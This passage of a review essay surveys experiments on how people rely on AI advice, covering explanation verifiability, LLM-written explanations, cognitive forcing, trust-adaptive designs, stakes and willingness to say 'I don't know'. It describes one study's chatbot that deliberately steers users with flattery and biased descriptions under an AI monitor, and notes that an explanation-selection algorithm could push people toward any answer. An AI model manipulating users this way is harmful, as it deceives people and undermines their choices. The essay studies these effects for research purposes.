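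Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They compare a maze, where the AI searches for a solution and the person checks it, to NP-complete problems, whose solutions may take an enormous search to find but are quick to check.

What an explanation lets the reader verify matters more than its style. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review. For some decisions, such as predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested, no explanation could let the reader verify the answer, because it depends partly on future events.

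An AI can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason in its explanation may reject the answer. Even if she does not reject it, she has to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation saves her no work.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, after the outcomes were known. Verifiability is also a matter of degree and depends on what the person knows, so classifying a study requires some judgement.

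They also make a testable prediction. Suppose a person has to decide which of three exits is nearest. Showing her only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because she would still have to measure the other two. Showing the shortest path to each exit should help, because she could then compare them.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can answer questions about a recommendation and write fluent reasons for it, which might make explanations easier to use. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI that was 70% accurate. One group had no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five standard kinds of explanation, such as one showing which facts about the applicant had mattered most. Two groups accessed the same explanations through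 a scripted chat, which in one version referred to the person's own reasons. The last group could question a GPT-4-based assistant in their own words.

| Interface | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat using the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
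| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

People with any of the four interfaces kept significantly fewer of their right answers when the AI contradicted them than people without explanations did, and those with the GPT-4 chat kept the fewest. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Neglect of the explanations cannot easily explain this result, because the chat groups had to view at least two per application and spent more than twice as long on the study as the group without explanations. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. They did not measure the illusion directly, but the GPT-4 group was also worst at identifying which facts had mattered to the AI. Fok and Weld's account fits too, since all five kinds of explanation describe how the model behaves without showing whether the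 applicant will repay.

In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote reasons for another model's predictions about income and rearrest, one for each fact in the case. GPT-4 had no access to the other model's workings, and its instructions gave the purpose as "enhancing human trust in AI system advice." Showing people these reasons, all at once or one at a time, did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

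Li and colleagues then had an algorithm choose which reasons to show. It estimated the best answer by combining the AI's prediction with an estimate of what the person would have answered alone, then picked the reasons most likely to lead the person to that answer. Overreliance fell significantly on both tasks. Accuracy was also higher than when people saw only the AI's recommendation, but this gain was significant only on the income task, not on the rearrest task. The algorithm worked mainly by showing evidence against the AI's prediction when that prediction was likely to be wrong. On the income task, 51% of the reasons it showed supported the AI's prediction when the prediction was right, compared with 21% when it was wrong.

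Overreliance did fall, but this doesn't show that people became better at checking, because the algorithm had already estimated the right answer and selected evidence to match it. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push people towards any answer, such as harsher judgments of defendants from one group.

Features that help people check an answer have done better at reducing overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong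 ones.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. A visible flaw can therefore reduce overreliance, as the original argument requires, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one. The researchers did not insert these contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the lower reliance.

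People may not become suspicious of an AI even after a run of bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a language model that had been wrong in the last four trials was as likely to persuade people as one that had been right. Reliance fell to near chance only when people were already very confident in their own answer and received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful.

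*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for language-model explanations. University students answered LSAT questions and solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. In a small study of the puzzles with 27 students, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when students saw the AI's answer. It was 49% after they also saw an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

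In a second puzzle study, 20 students received each kind of help, on puzzles chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. When the AI was wrong, students who had an explanation from a language model found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .055), so it is weak evidence that explanations made the errors harder to notice.

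The explanations helped considerably on the LSAT. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, and each group again had 20 students.

| Help given | Accepted right advice | Found the right answer after wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
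| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from students accepting more correct advice and 8 from students correcting more wrong advice, so the explanations reduced underreliance more than overreliance. The accuracy gain was clearly significant, but the evidence on error correction is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both results, which suggests a mistake in one of them. The study also cannot establish complementary performance, because no students answered the questions without AI.

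Fok and Weld classed LSAT arguments as explanations that do not allow verification, but these students may have been able to check some of them. One possible reason is that Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every LSAT option, whereas they asked the model used for the visual puzzles to explain only its chosen answer. The LSAT explanations therefore let students compare options, much as in Fok and Weld's example of showing a path to every exit. However, Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explaining the top two LSAT options, and Cohen and colleagues' two tasks also differed in the model and the kind of reasoning involved. An experiment that varied only the number of options explained could show whether that number matters.

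## Cognitive forcing, incentives and other ways to change how people use advice

An explanation helps people catch an error only if they use it to check the advice. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking for the person's own answer first. The idea comes from medicine, where diagnostic errors often come from putting the facts together badly rather than from a lack of knowledge. Remedies include teaching doctors about common biases and interrupting the diagnosis with a checklist, a compulsory pause or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which applies such interruptions to decisions made with AI advice, cites evidence that interrupting a diagnosis improves it more than teaching doctors about biases does.

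The theory behind forcing is that people usually think fast, using automatic shortcuts that work well for most everyday decisions. They avoid slow, deliberate thinking when they can because it takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people therefore rarely assess each explanation an AI gives. Instead, they act on a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. Forcing is meant to make them think slowly when they decide. It may also change the trade-off between effort and benefit that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, since someone who has already worked out an answer needs little extra effort to compare it with the AI's.

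### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Otherwise it failed to recognize that ingredient and recommended removing one with few carbohydrates.

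Some workers had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's advice with an explanation, which gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. One version of this design also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs used the same explanation but delayed it:

- **On request:** the advice appeared only if the worker clicked a button.
- **Own answer first:** the worker chose, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
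- **Wait:** the worker saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the table combines them.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
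| Found the best full replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Found the best full replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong full replacement | – | 30% | 26% |

Wrong advice with an ordinary explanation lowered people's scores on the choice of ingredient by 41 points, and cognitive forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. With forcing, overreliance on that choice fell significantly, from 64% to 48%. Overreliance on the full replacement fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

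Buçinca and colleagues also predicted that forcing would improve overall performance, but it did not. The AI was wrong on three of every twelve questions, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points, but it rose by 1. By this rough arithmetic, when the AI was right, people with forcing found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people with ordinary explanations. Forcing seems to have made people reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice, and both groups scored below the AI's 75% overall.

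### Trust, preference and enjoyment of thinking

After each set of questions, the workers rated how much they trusted the AI's suggestions and whether they would like to use the system often. When the AI was wrong, workers who gave lower ratings on either question tended to do better. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off in which people least like the designs that best protect them from the AI's mistakes.

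The averages support this only weakly. Workers found forcing more complex, but their ratings of trust (3.72 out of 5 with forcing, 3.91 without) and preference (3.62 and 3.78) did not differ significantly. The causation could also run the other way, because workers gave their ratings after answering, and those who had caught the AI's mistakes may have trusted it less as a result.

The researchers also divided the workers by need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best full replacements from 2% to 11% among workers high in the trait. Among those low in it, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who already do well and people who do not.

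On the choice of ingredient, however, the two halves gained almost equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). A significant gain in one half and a non-significant gain in the other doesn't establish that the gains differ. The halves differed more clearly in their attitudes. People who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the AI less with forcing, while the others rated it about the same with or without forcing.

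### Does forcing work elsewhere?

A gentler kind of forcing shows only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation. But they worked less well than complete ones, as Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watchdog*. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict this for a task like finding a path, where a complete explanation is easy to check and hiding part of it adds work.

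Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a psychiatry study in which Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) gave 373 participants AI recommendations about whether patients posed a risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' worry that forcing helps such people less.

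Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in conversations with a chatbot. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them with flattery, biased descriptions or other manipulation. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Two groups saw a warning when a separate AI monitor detected manipulation. One group could dismiss the warning, and the other had to type a reply before continuing.

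People without any monitor followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Those with the dismissable warning followed significantly fewer, 53.7%. Those who had to reply followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. With 30 people in each group, we cannot conclude that requiring a reply did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The software accepted any reply, so people could type a few letters and move on.

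Other evidence on warnings that do not force a response is mixed. People's ratings barely changed when Ventura and colleagues showed them a skin-lesion model's weaknesses. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a benefit, based on three experiments in a medical setting.

The effect of cognitive forcing may also depend on the question people have to answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared designs for reviewing AI plans, which list the steps an AI proposes before it writes a draft. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it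 failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

People asked to look for assumptions missed errors least often, and people asked a what-if question, which had them imagine a changed step, missed them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either question is better than no forcing. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, even though the people who were asked it overrelied the most.

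Ghosh and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their adjusted and unadjusted analyses conflict. The group given the assumptions question had the highest unadjusted accuracy, but after they adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the question was associated with 55% lower odds of an accurate verdict than no forcing. Accuracy on tasks with errors was lower before adjustment but higher after it. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted model had mistakenly been set up to predict inaccurate verdicts instead of accurate ones, in which case it would support the assumptions question.

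### Adapting to the user's trust

These designs all treat users the same way, whether they are inclined to accept the next recommendation or dismiss it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), the AI changed its behaviour according to the user's current trust. Lay participants answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, in sequences of 30 cases. In each case, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

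These ratings correlated with what people did next. When the AI contradicted them, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. This supports the premise that trust guides reliance, but the data are pooled across many people, so they mix changes in one person's trust with differences between people.

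The adaptive AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or below, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama-3.1-8B to help 60 people with science questions. The results below cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
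| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Results with the simulated AI were similar. Giving explanations in every case was less effective, and always giving supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays that added no information. Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, but displaying "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice did not help when trust was low.

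This method does not require an estimate of the right answer, as Li and colleagues' algorithm for choosing which reasons to show does, but it does require a measure of the user's trust. People rarely rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from records such as how often the AI had recently been right, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with participants' own ratings. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a doctor may not learn it for weeks, if ever.

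The comparison also has a statistical weakness. An explanation can change a person's trust in later cases, so the moments of low trust in the two groups may involve different kinds of people and questions. Each group was small too, with 30 lay participants or 20 doctors.

A fixed threshold also doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Trust of 9 out of 10 may be reasonable if the AI is much more accurate than its user, and giving the user reasons for doubt could then lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with what the AI can do.

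### Raising the stakes

People might also think harder if they had more to lose from mistakes. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found the opposite on a task where advice was harder to check.

Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. A creature was ill if it had at least two of a set of symptoms. Participants judged 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI that was right on 28. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would begin to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they would begin to lose a £4.50 bonus below 90%. Everyone received £4.50.

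With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took longer on each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also made significantly more errors when the AI was wrong. Its median relative self-reliance was 33%, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .054). Relative AI reliance was similar in the two groups.

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a picture were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice. Johnson concludes that under raised stakes, longer deliberation was associated with more deference to wrong advice. But the model's estimates for the raised-stakes group imply almost no relationship between time and keeping a right answer. They seem to support only the weaker conclusion that extra time stopped helping.

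Johnson suggests that the pictures left people unsure of their own judgement, so they deferred to the AI under pressure. This would explain why the result differed from the one with mazes, where people could prove a path wrong with extra effort. However, the two groups rated the diagnoses as similarly important, so it is unclear how well the experiment changed the stakes people felt. The bonus also depended on total accuracy, while the maze bonus rewarded each correct answer.

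### Advice that is almost always wrong

In most of these experiments, people had to choose an answer, but outside the laboratory they can often decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether AI advice changes how often people decline. In five experiments published in July 2026, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

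In the first experiment, 36% of responses were "I don't know" or the equivalent when people had no AI, compared with 6% when they could ask for its advice. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Later experiments added incentives for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the results of the experiment that reminded people of the incentive before every question:

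| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no incentive | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no incentive | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, incentive | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, incentive | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When the AI was available, people gave wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". They must also have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, because the share of right answers without an incentive fell from 28% to 11%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without an incentive rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when the AI was available.

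Incentives made people ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3, in the experiment shown) and answer more accurately when the AI was available. They also made people decline somewhat more often in this experiment, but not in the previous one, where participants read about the payments only at the start. Following the AI was expensive even with the incentive. At the rates in the table, six questions would cost a person with AI about 36 cents on average, compared with about 3 cents for a person without it.

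The effect did not depend on people choosing to consult the AI. In the last experiment, its advice appeared automatically, and "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% when there was no incentive. Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of incentives on declining to answer, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments with incentives.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions the AI would fail. Someone who had usually seen chatbots answer such questions correctly could reasonably follow the advice here, and newer models often did answer most of these six questions correctly. In Fok and Weld's terms, Marcoccia and colleagues judge people by outcome rather than strategy. The stronger evidence of a problem is that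 people accepted the AI's answer even when they could have answered correctly themselves, though a strong expectation that the AI was right might explain that too.

Advice that is almost always wrong is useful for measuring overreliance, because every acceptance is a potential error and researchers don't have to wait for rare mistakes. It cannot show appropriate reliance, because someone who spots each error and someone who rejects all AI advice would both score zero on overreliance. Underreliance and relative AI reliance can barely be measured, because there is almost no right advice to reject. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on declining is untested for an AI that is usually right.

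For the same reason, the benefit of the incentives may not carry over to settings with better advice. Suppose people are right 30% of the time without advice, and an incentive makes them reject an extra tenth of all advice at random. Their accuracy rises by 3 points if the advice is always wrong, but falls by 6 points if it is right 90% of the time.
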